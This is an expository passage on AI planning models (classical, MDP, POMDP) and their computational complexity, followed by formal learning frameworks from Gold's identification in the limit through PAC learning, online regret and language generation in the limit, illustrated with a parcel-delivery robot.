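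If the gripper may miss, no fixed plan is guaranteed to work. The robot can try ten times in a row, but it may miss every time, and a model without probabilities cannot represent that ten misses are less likely than one.

### Planning with sensing

Geffner and Bonet model a sensor by adding a set of readings and a rule Z(s, a) that gives the readings possible in state s after action a. The tuple becomes (S, S₀, G, A, F, Z, c). A solution is a policy that maps belief states to actions. If a camera shows whether the parcel is in A, the robot needs three actions when the parcel is there and four when the parcel is in C.

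A harder example is the Wumpus world, a standard textbook exercise in artificial intelligence. An agent has to fetch gold from a grid of 16 cells that also contains three deadly pits and a monster called the wumpus. It feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the wumpus. If it notices neither in its first cell, both neighbouring cells are safe. Geffner and Bonet count about 35 million states, and each observation rules some of them out. A cautious agent enters a cell only if the cell is safe in every state that remains possible.

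Sensing also solves the problem of the unreliable gripper. If the robot can always see whether it holds the parcel, it can keep picking until it does, then move and drop. It could miss forever, so whether this policy is a solution depends on the success criterion. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, accepts a policy if it never leads to a situation from which it can no longer reach the goal. If each possible result of an action has nonzero probability, such a policy succeeds with probability 1. Under a stricter criterion that limits the number of actions, the parcel problem has no solution.

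### Markov decision processes

The firm probably wants to know how many attempts the robot usually needs, which requires probabilities. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple (S, A, T, R, G). T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and the process ends when it reaches a state in G. The robot always knows the current state. A solution is a policy π that gives an action π(s) for every state s, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. If the firm wants to minimize cost, the reward for each step is minus its cost, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

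Suppose that picking works with probability 0.8 and that moving and dropping always work. The plan pick, move, drop succeeds with probability

0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8.

A fixed plan with k picks succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2ᵏ, which is 96% for two picks and 99.2% for three but never reaches 1. A policy that repeats the pick until it works succeeds with probability 1, because the probability of k misses in a row, 0.2ᵏ, shrinks towards zero as k grows.

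The expected cost of this policy follows from an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let J(s) be the expected total cost of following policy π from state s. The robot first takes the action a = π(s) and pays c(s, a). It then arrives in some state s′, from which it can expect to pay a further J(s′). This is the step where the model's main assumption enters: what happens next depends only on the current state, so it makes no difference how the robot got to s′. The robot does not know in advance which s′ it will reach, so we average over the possibilities:

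J(s) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′, and J(s) = 0 if s is a goal state. In words, the expected cost from here is the cost of the next action plus the average expected cost from wherever that action leads.

For the parcel, let every action cost 1 and work backwards:

- Robot and parcel in B, parcel held: only the drop remains, so J = 1.
- Robot and parcel in A, parcel held: the robot moves and then drops, so J = 1 + 1 = 2.
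- Start: the robot picks. With probability 0.8 it then holds the parcel and has a cost of 2 ahead of it, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it started, so J = 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2J.

The last equation simplifies to 0.8J = 2.6, so J = 3.25. The robot needs 3.25 actions on average, of which 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 are picks.

To find the best policy, one takes the cheapest action in each state:

J*(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J*(s′)].

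Suppose the robot also has a slow grip that always works but costs as much as 1.5 ordinary actions. Using it brings the total cost to 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the ordinary pick is better on average. Under worst-case analysis, the slow grip is better at any finite cost, because the ordinary pick might miss forever. Geffner and Bonet point out that many sensible problems have an infinite worst-case cost but a modest expected cost. Their example is making an omelette when some eggs are bad and the cook has to check them one at a time.

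The robot's task ends when it delivers the parcel, but some tasks have no natural end. For these, researchers often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step that passes before the reward arrives. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, distinguishes such discounted-reward MDPs from goal MDPs, where the policy must reach the goal with probability 1 and should do so cheaply. The discounted Bellman equation is

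V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The two criteria can lead to different actions. Suppose a chute from A to B delivers the parcel in a single action with probability 0.85 and otherwise breaks it, delivery is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Using the chute is then worth 0.85. Once the robot holds the parcel in A, carrying it is worth 0.9, because the reward comes one step after the next action. From the start, carrying is worth V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2V), so V ≈ 0.79. The discounted criterion therefore favours the chute, while the goal criterion rules it out because a broken parcel can never arrive. This comparison leaves open whether any reward captures what the firm wants.

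### Partially observable Markov decision processes

Suppose the robot can no longer see whether its gripper is empty and must rely on a sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the gripper holds the parcel. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Geffner and Bonet obtain this model from the model with sensing by replacing each set of possibilities with a probability distribution. The POMDP is a tuple (S, b₀, G, A, T, Z, c), where b₀(s) is the probability that s is the initial state and Z(o | s, a) is the probability of the reading o in state s after action a.

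A belief state now assigns a probability to every state. After one pick, and before any reading, the probability that the robot holds the parcel is 0.8. The sensor can then read "empty" in two ways:

- The robot holds the parcel and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- The gripper is empty and the sensor is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

So the probability that the robot holds the parcel, given this reading, is

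0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31.

The robot may well be holding the parcel even though a fairly good sensor reads "empty", because most picks succeed. If the sensor reads "held", the same calculation gives a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97 that the robot is holding the parcel.

A solution is a policy that maps these beliefs to actions. The success criterion can be the probability of reaching the goal or the expected cost. Suppose an empty-handed trip to B costs the firm as much as ten actions. After the reading "held", leaving at once carries an expected loss of 10 × 0.027 = 0.27, which is less than the cost of another pick. After "empty", the expected loss from leaving is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. Another pick costs 1 and cuts that loss to a fifth, about 1.4, so the robot should try again. In general, the Bellman equation still applies, with beliefs in place of states:

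J*(b) = min over a of [c(b, a) + Σ Pr(o | b, a) J*(b′)],

where c(b, a) is the average cost of a under the belief b, the sum runs over all readings o, and b′ is the belief after action a and reading o.

Tracking only the set of possible states would be useless with this sensor. Either reading can occur whether or not the robot holds the parcel, so neither rules out a state and no plan is certain to work. With probabilities, the robot can act on the difference between 31% and 97%. But the probabilities depend on how the errors arise. If the robot reads the sensor again without picking and gets "empty" a second time, the probability that it holds the parcel falls from 31% to about 5%, provided errors in the two readings are independent. If a bent contact causes the same error both times, the probability stays at 31%.

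### How hard each problem is

The difficulty of a planning problem depends on how it is written down. An explicit description lists every state separately. A compact one lists facts, as STRIPS does, and n facts can describe up to 2ⁿ states.

When the states are listed explicitly, classical planning can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. States are like places on a map and actions are like one-way roads, so ordinary route-finding methods work. But 100 true-or-false facts allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. Geffner and Bonet calculate that a computer visiting ten million states per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to visit them all, about 300,000 times the age of the universe.

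Bylander proved that deciding whether a compact classical problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means that this decision problem is in PSPACE and is as hard as any problem there. To show that it is in PSPACE, he observed that a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Such a plan may be too long to store, but a program can check whether one exists without storing it. The program tries each state as a halfway point, checks whether the first half is possible, and then reuses the same memory to check the second half. It splits each half in the same way. After n rounds of halving, only single steps remain, so the program stores only a few states per round. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Bylander translated any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory into a planning problem that has a plan exactly when the computation accepts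 its input.

The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, and every precondition requires a fact to be true. Picking, moving and dropping fit these limits. Planning becomes polynomial if actions also never delete facts. Geffner describes how planning programs use this by solving a simplified problem without delete lists and taking the length of its plan as an estimate of the real plan's length. Suppose the robot has to deliver the parcel and return to A. The real plan takes four actions, but three are enough in the simplified problem, because moving to B doesn't delete the fact that the robot is in A. The estimate is slightly too low, but it is quick to compute, and the program uses it to choose which states to explore first.

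Rintanen traces the extra difficulty of the non-probabilistic models to two sources. Without full sensing, the program has to reason about sets of states, and 2ⁿ states form 2^(2ⁿ) sets. When actions can turn out in several ways and the robot can observe the result, the plan also has to branch. Either source makes compact planning harder, and the two together make it harder still:

| Model | Compact description | Explicit description |
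|---|---|---|
| Classical | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| No sensing, certain success | EXPSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| Full sensing, success with probability 1 | EXP-complete | polynomial time |
| Partial sensing, success with probability 1 | 2-EXP-complete | in EXP |
| MDP | EXP-complete | P-complete |
| POMDP, no more steps than states | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, no limit on steps | undecidable | undecidable |

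EXP contains the problems that take at most 2^p(n) steps on inputs of size n, for some polynomial p. 2-EXP allows 2^(2^p(n)) steps, and EXPSPACE allows 2^p(n) units of memory. A P-complete problem takes polynomial time, but using many processors probably cannot speed it up much. If a problem is undecidable, no program answers it correctly in every case.

*Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) proved the result for planning without sensing. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved those for explicit MDPs and for explicit POMDPs with a limited number of steps. It also showed that a robot most likely could not act optimally in every POMDP using only quick calculations made as it acts, even if its designers had unlimited time to prepare.

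According to Rintanen, the last row of the table follows from a theorem that Madani, Hanks and Condon proved about planning without sensing. It is easy to work out that three blind picks get the parcel into the gripper 99.2% of the time. In other problems, though, longer and longer plans may keep raising the probability of success, and there is no general way to compute when to stop looking for a better one. Rintanen explains that this difficulty disappears if the plan has to succeed with probability 1, because the exact probabilities then no longer matter and there are only finitely many sets of states to consider.

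A still more compact description can make even classical planning harder. Chen and colleagues note that it is EXPSPACE-complete when the description uses templates such as "move x from y to z" instead of listing each action. Using templates doesn't change the robot's problem, but it shortens the input, and complexity theorists measure difficulty relative to input length.

Bylander took his results as discouraging for general-purpose planning, and argued that an intractable theory cannot explain intelligence because no creature has time for intractable computations. Geffner and Bonet answer that the results rule out only a program that solves every problem efficiently. A program can still solve infinitely many problems from areas its designers never considered. They are right about what the theorems imply, but their answer leaves open which problems a given program will solve quickly, which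 matters when, for example, a robot must decide within a second.

### What the models leave out

None of these models represents another agent with aims of its own. If a second robot sometimes moves the parcel, an engineer can treat its actions as chance events, like slips of the gripper, as long as its behaviour is steady. If it adapts to what the first robot does, the probabilities in T change whenever the engineer changes the policy, and the calculated costs are no longer reliable. When other agents are involved and there are no data about them, Haslum and Jonsson suggest leaving out probabilities and planning for everything the agents might do.

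The models also leave out time. Actions happen one after another, and an action with a cost of 1 does not necessarily take one minute. The models cannot directly express that the robot must reach B before the door locks at noon, or that a colleague can load the robot while it charges. An engineer can add a clock to the state, which multiplies the number of states, or use one of the extensions that Chen and colleagues list for deadlines, continuous change, several agents and actions with durations.

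A planner also chooses only among the actions someone has described. A robot whose description contains only pick, move and drop will never ask a person for help. Fikes and Nilsson wanted STRIPS to combine its actions into new ones and save them for later, so that a designer would not have to supply every useful procedure in advance. These new actions would still have been made up of the original ones.

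Goals are fixed as well. If the firm decides halfway that it wants the parcel in C, the policy still delivers it to B. The robot can then replan from its current state. If the designer foresees that orders may change, she can instead include the current order in the state.

The assumption behind the Bellman equation can also hide things. In the MDP above, the tenth pick is as likely to work as the first, however often the robot has missed. But suppose that 5% of parcels are stuck to the shelf. After three misses, the probability that this parcel is stuck is

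0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.87.

A person would give up and call someone, but the robot keeps trying. The designer can fix this by including in the state whether the parcel is stuck. The robot cannot observe that directly, so the MDP becomes a POMDP.

### Choosing a model

Geffner lists several ways in which planning models differ, including uncertainty about the start and the actions, the type of sensing, and the objective. For a designer, these become questions about the task:

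- Can an action fail in a way that matters? If not, classical planning is enough.
- Will the robot know what happened before it has to act again? If it will, it needs a policy over states. If it can only find out partly, it needs a policy over beliefs, and if it has no sensors at all, only a fixed plan is possible.
- Does the firm care about the average cost, the worst case, or the chance of success? Averages and chances of success require probabilities. If failure is unacceptable, it is enough to know what can happen.
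- Does the task end? If it does, a goal is the natural way to state it, and if it continues indefinitely, rewards usually are. In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen describes this as part of the main division in the field, but studies problems that combine goals with endless operation.
- How does the designer know what the actions do? Chen and colleagues rank the possibilities, from a full, structured description, through a simulator that the robot can query, to a single life in which it learns only from what happens to it. At the lower levels, the robot has to learn before it can plan, or while it plans.

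The other models are roughly special cases of a POMDP, but choosing a POMDP every time means specifying more numbers. The parcel task with two rooms has six states, since the robot can be in two places and the parcel in three. With three actions, a classical model needs 18 entries, one for each combination of state and action. An MDP needs up to 90 independent probabilities. A POMDP with a two-valued sensor needs up to 18 more for the sensor and 5 for the initial belief. Most of these probabilities are obviously 0 or 1, but the others require data. To measure the gripper's success rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 250 test picks.

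Sometimes the best policy doesn't depend on the exact probability of success. If the ordinary pick is the robot's only way to grip the parcel, the best policy is to repeat it until it works, whether it works 80% of the time or 30%. A model that includes only the fact that picks can fail leads to the same policy, so the engineer doesn't need to test how often they succeed. If the slow grip is also available, the engineer needs to know only whether the ordinary pick works more than two thirds of the time, since 1 / p is less than 1.5 exactly when p is greater than 2/3.

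A rich model can also be so hard to solve that the designer has to settle for an approximate solution, which may be worse than an exact solution to a simpler problem. She can instead limit the form of the solution, for example to policies that depend only on the current sensor reading. Geffner reports that finding such a policy is NP-complete for explicit non-probabilistic problems with partial sensing. These policies are easier to find than policies over beliefs, but a robot following one has no memory, so it cannot combine the current reading with earlier ones.

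Another way is to plan with a simple model and correct the plan along the way. Geffner describes programs that assume uncertain outcomes will turn out well, make a classical plan, follow it until an observation contradicts it, and then plan again. With a reliable gripper sensor, this works for the parcel. The robot plans to pick, move and drop, and if it notices a miss, it makes the same plan again, so it also needs 3.25 actions on average. How such methods compare with richer models in practice has to be tested by experiment, but they clearly depend on mistakes being reversible. If a classical model of the chute includes only its usual result, the best plan under that model is to use the chute, and the robot doesn't discover that the parcel can break until it has broken it.

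## Learning as a family of formal problems

A planner works from a description of what each action does. When nobody can supply that description, the planner has to learn it from data. Computer scientists have formalized this task in several models, which differ in what the learner must achieve, what data it gets and who chooses the data. In several of these models, an imaginary opponent chooses the data, which is a form of worst-case analysis.

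| Model | Data | Who chooses the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | things the rule covers | an opponent, who must show all of them eventually | the right rule, from some point on |
| PAC learning | cases with the right answer | chance | probably a rule with few errors |
| Agnostic learning | cases with an answer that no rule may fit | chance | probably a rule close to the best available |
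| Online learning | one case at a time, with the answer afterwards | an opponent | few mistakes, or few more than the best rule makes |
| Universal prediction | a sequence of bits | any computer program | few mistakes |
| Generation in the limit | things the rule covers | an opponent, as in the first row | new valid examples, from some point on |

### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold proposed the first of these models in 1967 to study how anyone can learn a language from examples. A language here is a set of strings, and since strings can be numbered, sets of whole numbers can serve as examples. An opponent picks a language K from a collection that the learner knows, then lists the members of K one at a time. The order is arbitrary and repetitions are allowed, but every member must eventually appear. After each one, the learner names a language. The learner identifies K in the limit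 if, from some point on, it always names K. To succeed, it must do this for every K in the collection and every allowed listing.

The learner receives no examples labeled as outside K and no feedback on whether its guesses are right. It also doesn't have to detect when it has succeeded.

The collection of all finite sets is easy to identify. The learner guesses the set of numbers it has seen so far, and once the last new number has appeared, every guess is correct. But Gold proved that a collection containing all finite languages and at least one infinite one is not learnable in this exact sense (Alves, 2021, *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*).

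To see why, add the set of all positive whole numbers to the finite sets, and suppose a learner can identify every finite set. The opponent lists 1, 1, 1, and so on. This could be a complete listing of {1}, so the learner must eventually name {1}. The opponent then lists 2 repeatedly until the learner names {1, 2}, and then moves to 3. Continuing this way, the opponent lists every positive whole number, so K is the infinite set. But the learner names a finite set infinitely often, so it never settles on K. Any learner that can identify all the finite sets therefore fails on the infinite one. The same argument works for any other infinite language.

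Positive examples can refute a guess that is too small but never one that is too large. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages avoid this difficulty. Leaving aside a condition about computability, each language L in the collection must have a finite sample of members that no proper subset of L in the collection also contains. A collection made up of the set of all positive whole numbers and all its finite subsets fails this condition, because any finite sample of the full set is itself one of those subsets.

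If the opponent must also list the things outside K and label them as such, the learner can succeed. It can go down a numbered list of candidates and name the first that fits every example so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of K, whether too small or too large, will eventually contradict some example. The task was impossible because the learner saw only examples from K, which is why cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem in arguments about what children must know from birth, as Johnson (2004) describes.

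Even where identification is possible, the guarantee doesn't limit how many examples the learner may need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can name the second until it sees a string of odd length, then switch to the first. But the opponent can withhold odd-length strings for as long as it likes, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

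### Probably approximately correct learning

The firm with the delivery robot needs learning to finish by a deadline and can tolerate a few errors. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) described learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming. He required the learner to finish in a reasonable number of steps, but allowed it to be slightly wrong and occasionally to fail completely. This framework is known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

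The world in this model consists of a set of cases, an unknown probability distribution D over them, and an unknown rule c that answers yes or no for each case. The learner knows a hypothesis class H that contains c. It receives m cases drawn independently from D, each with the right answer, and returns a rule h. The error of h is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new case from D:

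err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

H is PAC learnable if some algorithm, for every target rule c in H, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, returns a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. As the mathematician Jeremy Kun explains, the "probably" in "probably approximately correct" is there because a random sample from D may be unrepresentative. The guarantee must still hold for every c and every D, not just for most distributions.

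Suppose the robot has to predict whether a street will be blocked, using ten yes-or-no features of the day, such as whether it is raining and whether there is a market. Suppose also that the true rule is a conjunction, for example "the street is blocked when there is a market and it is not raining". A conjunction can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. The firm wants an error of at most ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The number of examples follows in five steps:

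1. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A bad rule gives the right answer on a random day with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The days are independent, so a bad rule gives the right answer on all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. There are at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of them fits all m days is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is less than |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
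4. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm).
5. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) states this as an upper bound on the number of examples needed. For the robot, the bound is (10.99 + 3.00) / 0.1 ≈ 139.8, so 140 days are enough. Step 4 only simplifies the formula, and without it 133 days would be enough.

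After 140 days, the robot can adopt any conjunction that fits all of them. It can find one easily. It starts with a rule that requires every feature to be both true and false, which makes twenty conditions, and whenever it sees a blocked day, it removes the conditions that day did not meet. The starting rule is not one of the 59,049, because no day can satisfy it, but adding it to the class leaves the bound at 140.

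In about one town in twenty, the robot may end up with a bad rule, and the guarantee gives the firm no way to tell whether it is in such a town. Even a good rule may make all its errors on snowy days, because the guarantee covers only the average error over D. The guarantee also fails if the traffic changes, because the robot then faces days from a different distribution. And a 10% error limit may be too loose to be useful. If a bridge is closed on 3% of afternoons, the rule "never closed" meets that limit without any data.

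The bound is as low as 140 because H excludes almost all possible rules. Ten features allow 1,024 kinds of day and therefore 2^1024 rules. If H contained them all, the same formula would give a bound of 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of kinds of day. With H limited to conjunctions, an extra feature only triples its size, which raises the bound by 11 examples.

Some infinite classes of rules are learnable, even though counting the rules no longer helps. In Kun's example, the unknown rule is an interval. Suppose the bridge is closed every day between two unknown times. The robot can take the earliest and latest times at which it has found the bridge closed, and predict that it is closed between them. It can be wrong only in the two gaps between these times and the true ones. A gap has probability above ε/2 only if all m examples missed a slice of probability ε/2 at that end, so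 the probability of an error above ε is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ᵐ. To keep this probability below δ, (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are enough, which is 74 for the firm's values of ε and δ. For infinite classes in general, theorists replace the count of rules with a measure of how varied the rules are.

### Agnostic learning

The argument above applies only if some conjunction fits the robot's log. Often none will, because two days with the same ten features can turn out differently. Shafer (2021) points out in *Agnostic PAC, Uniform Convergence and the VC Dimension* that the PAC definition doesn't model noise, since it assumes that the case determines the answer.

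Agnostic learning drops this assumption. D is now a distribution over pairs of a case and an answer, and the learner has to come close to the best rule in its class:

err(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of err(h′) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The simplest method is to pick the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. Suppose that every rule in the class has a sample error rate within ε/2 of its true error rate. Let the best rule be the one with the lowest true error rate. Its sample error rate is at most ε/2 above its true rate, and the chosen rule's sample error rate is no higher than that. The chosen rule's true error rate is at most ε/2 above its sample rate, so it is at most ε above the best rule's true error rate.

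How many examples make all the estimates this accurate? By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the estimate for a single rule is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over all |H| rules, as the lecture slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* do, gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For the 59,049 conjunctions, the right-hand side is just over 2,935, about 21 times the PAC bound. In PAC learning, a single error is enough to discard a rule. Here even the best rule makes errors, so the robot has to measure how often each rule fails. Measuring the gripper's success rate to within five percentage points took about 250 picks, and measuring 59,049 error rates to the same precision takes about twelve times as many. Halving ε to 0.05 doubles the PAC bound to 280 and quadruples the agnostic bound to about 11,740.

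The guarantee that requires the larger number assumes less about the world, but it is also less useful to the firm. If the best conjunction is wrong on 30% of days, a robot that is wrong on 40% has succeeded. The firm can find out whether the class contains a good rule only by looking at the error rates. Finding the rule with the fewest errors can also be hard. With ten features, a computer can try every conjunction, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for any number of features. If one exists, every problem in NP has an efficient solution.

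### Mistake bounds and regret

The last two models separate learning from use. The robot collects its sample first, and the firm judges only the rule it ends up with. A robot that starts work on its first day needs a criterion that counts mistakes as they happen.

In online learning, the robot sees the day's features, predicts the answer, and then sees the correct one. An opponent who knows the robot's method chooses each day and its answer, so the days are not assumed to come from a probability distribution. The only constraint on the opponent is that some rule in H must fit all the answers. The robot succeeds if its total number of mistakes stays within a limit.

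The halving algorithm keeps a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far and predicts what the majority of them predict. When it makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and it deletes them. If it starts with 59,049 conjunctions, at most 59,049 / 2¹⁵ ≈ 1.8 rules remain after 15 mistakes. The only rule left is then the true one, so the algorithm makes at most 15 mistakes.

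The method of striking out conditions, used online, makes at most 11 mistakes, which improves on the bound of 15. It never strikes out a condition that belongs to the true rule, so it errs only by failing to predict a blockage. After the first such mistake it strikes out exactly ten conditions, and after each later one it strikes out at least one more. It also takes much less computation than the halving algorithm. With 100 features, it starts with 200 conditions, while the halving algorithm would have to keep track of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ rules.

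Because 15 counts mistakes and 140 counts examples, comparing them doesn't show that the robot learns ten times faster online. The opponent can show the robot easy days for ten years and save the hard ones for the eleventh, so the firm can't use the bound of 15 to predict when the mistakes will end. The bound also requires the robot to hear the right answer every day, which it doesn't if it stays away from streets it believes are blocked.

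The interval example shows how much the opponent matters. Suppose the bridge closes at noon and reopens at an unknown time before one o'clock. The opponent asks about half past twelve and declares the robot's answer wrong, which leaves half an hour of possible reopening times. It then asks about the middle of that half hour. If times can be infinitely precise, the opponent can force any number of mistakes this way. The same class needs only 74 examples when the times are random.

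When no rule in H is perfect, the robot may keep making mistakes forever. Theorists then measure its regret, which is the number of mistakes it has made after T days minus the number the best single rule in H would have made on the same days.

No deterministic method can keep regret low. The opponent could present the same market day every time and always declare the robot's prediction wrong. The rules "always blocked" and "blocked unless there is a market" give opposite predictions for this day, so one of them is right on at least half of the T days. The robot is never right, so its regret is at least T/2.

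The robot can avoid this by choosing at random, if the opponent must fix each answer before the robot chooses. It gives every rule a weight, multiplies the weight by a number below 1 whenever the rule is wrong, and each day follows one rule picked with probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable multiplier, its expected regret is at most √(T ln |H| / 2). For the conjunctions, this bound is about 23 mistakes more than the best conjunction makes in 100 days, 74 more in 1,000 days and 234 more in 10,000 days. Averaged per day, the bound falls from 23% to 2.3%, so in the long run the robot does almost as well as the best conjunction, even if that conjunction is often wrong.

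### Universal prediction

Each of these guarantees refers to a class that somebody chose. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose class contains every pattern a computer program can produce.

The data are a sequence of bits, for example 1 for each day on which the street was blocked and 0 for each day on which it was open. Programs in a fixed programming language are also strings of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. Each program of k bits has weight 2^(−k), so short programs count for more. Because no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. After seeing x, the predictor compares M(x0) with M(x1) and predicts the bit with the larger weight.

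Suppose some program of k bits produces the sequence. That program always fits the bits seen so far, so the remaining weight never falls below 2^(−k). Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the right bit had at most half of it. The predictor can therefore be wrong at most k times. This is the same argument as for the halving algorithm, with weights in place of a count of rules. If a 200-bit program describes the pattern of blockages, the predictor makes at most 200 mistakes in total. Solomonoff also proved a similar result for sequences that are partly random, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

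No computer can run this predictor, or any other predictor guaranteed to make only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, a short program can simulate it and output the opposite of each prediction. This produces a computable sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. One can approximate M by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no general way to compute how close the approximation is.

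The choice of programming language matters too. A pattern that takes 200 bits in one language may take 10,000 in another, and a bound of 10,000 mistakes is of little use to a firm with a year of data. A pattern's lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but this limit helps only when the sequence is much longer than the translator.

### Generating without identifying

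A firm that wants to test next year's rounds on invented days of traffic needs a learner that produces new examples. Language models do something similar when they write new sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalized this goal by keeping Gold's opponent and data and changing only the success criterion. After each example, the learner outputs a string. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet appeared in the data. The languages must all be infinite, because otherwise the learner would run out of new strings.

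They proved that one method succeeds for every countable collection, meaning any that can be written as a list L₁, L₂, L₃, and so on. The contrast with Gold's result is plainest for arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, some with a first member and some endless in both directions. No learner can identify all of these. An opponent can list 0, 1, 2, and so on until the learner names the progression that starts at 0, then add −1 and continue upwards until the learner names the one that starts at −1. If the opponent continues this way, it lists every whole number while the learner keeps changing its answer. Generation is easy because a learner that has seen 5 and 8 can output 11, 14 and 17, which are in every progression that contains 5 and 8.

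That method relies on strings that belong to every remaining candidate, and there may be none. Suppose each language is an arithmetic progression with a first member, plus any finite set of stray numbers. Everything seen so far might be stray, so no new number is certain to belong to K. The learner can still take the two largest numbers seen so far, i < j, and output j + (j − i). Once the opponent has used up the stray numbers and shown a few more members of the progression, every output is correct. The learner can never tell whether this has happened.

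For an arbitrary list, one might generate from the first language that fits the data. This fails for Gold's reason: if that language is larger than K, no example will ever refute it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead call a language critical at step t if it fits the data so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step t, the learner looks at the first t languages, takes the last critical one among them, and outputs a new string from it. Let K be number z on the list. The proof has three steps:

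1. K becomes critical at some point and stays so. Only finitely many languages come before it. Each of those that does not contain all of K lacks some member of K, and when the opponent lists that member, the language no longer fits.
2. Of any two critical languages, the later one lies inside the earlier one, by definition.
3. So once K is critical and t is at least z, the last critical language among the first t is either K or a language inside K. Every string in it is valid.

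The learner never finds out which language is K. It doesn't have to, because a guess that is too small counts as a success in this model, though it would be a failure in Gold's. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that an ordinary program can carry out the method if it can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

If the list is finite, the learner can avoid all errors after a fixed number of examples. Let m be the largest number of strings shared by any group of languages on the list that have only finitely many strings in common. After m + 1 different examples, the languages that still fit must have infinitely many strings in common, so the learner can safely output those. If the list consists of the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, the learner needs no examples, although no fixed number is enough to identify K. For infinite lists, the time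 of the last error can depend on K and on the order of the examples. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) defines stricter versions of the problem that forbid one or both kinds of dependence.

### Adding breadth to the definition

The criterion is too easy to meet. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that has to generate positive whole numbers and outputs only powers of 10. Every output is valid, but the learner misses almost all positive whole numbers. Similarly, a firm that asked for realistic days of traffic could receive only quiet Sundays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their method tends towards this behaviour because it keeps moving to languages further down the list, which may be increasingly sparse subsets of K.

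The most demanding repair requires a generator whose possible outputs eventually include every unseen string of K and nothing outside K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied this requirement with randomly drawn examples. They proved that a large class of language models, including those that produce text one piece at a time, cannot meet it for most collections. Anyone who could work out which strings such a generator might produce would have identified K, so the requirement brings back Gold's problem. If the generator also receives examples of strings outside K, the task becomes possible for every countable collection, as identification does.

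Kleinberg and Fan Wei made breadth a matter of degree in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). List the strings of K in some fixed order, such as order of importance, and let O be the set of strings that the learner ever outputs. The lower density of O in K is

lim inf, as n grows, of (number of the first n strings of K that are in O) / n.

Roughly, a lower density of 1/2 means that the learner eventually covers at least half of every sufficiently long initial part of the list. The original method has density zero for some collections. Kleinberg and Wei's first paper gave a method that guarantees 1/8, and their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this to 1/2. No deterministic method can do better, even if it knows K from the start, because the opponent can keep listing the first string that neither side has used, leaving the learner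 about every second string. The same paper also covers the case where the opponent permanently withholds part of K. If the part the opponent shows has lower density α, the learner can still guarantee α/2.

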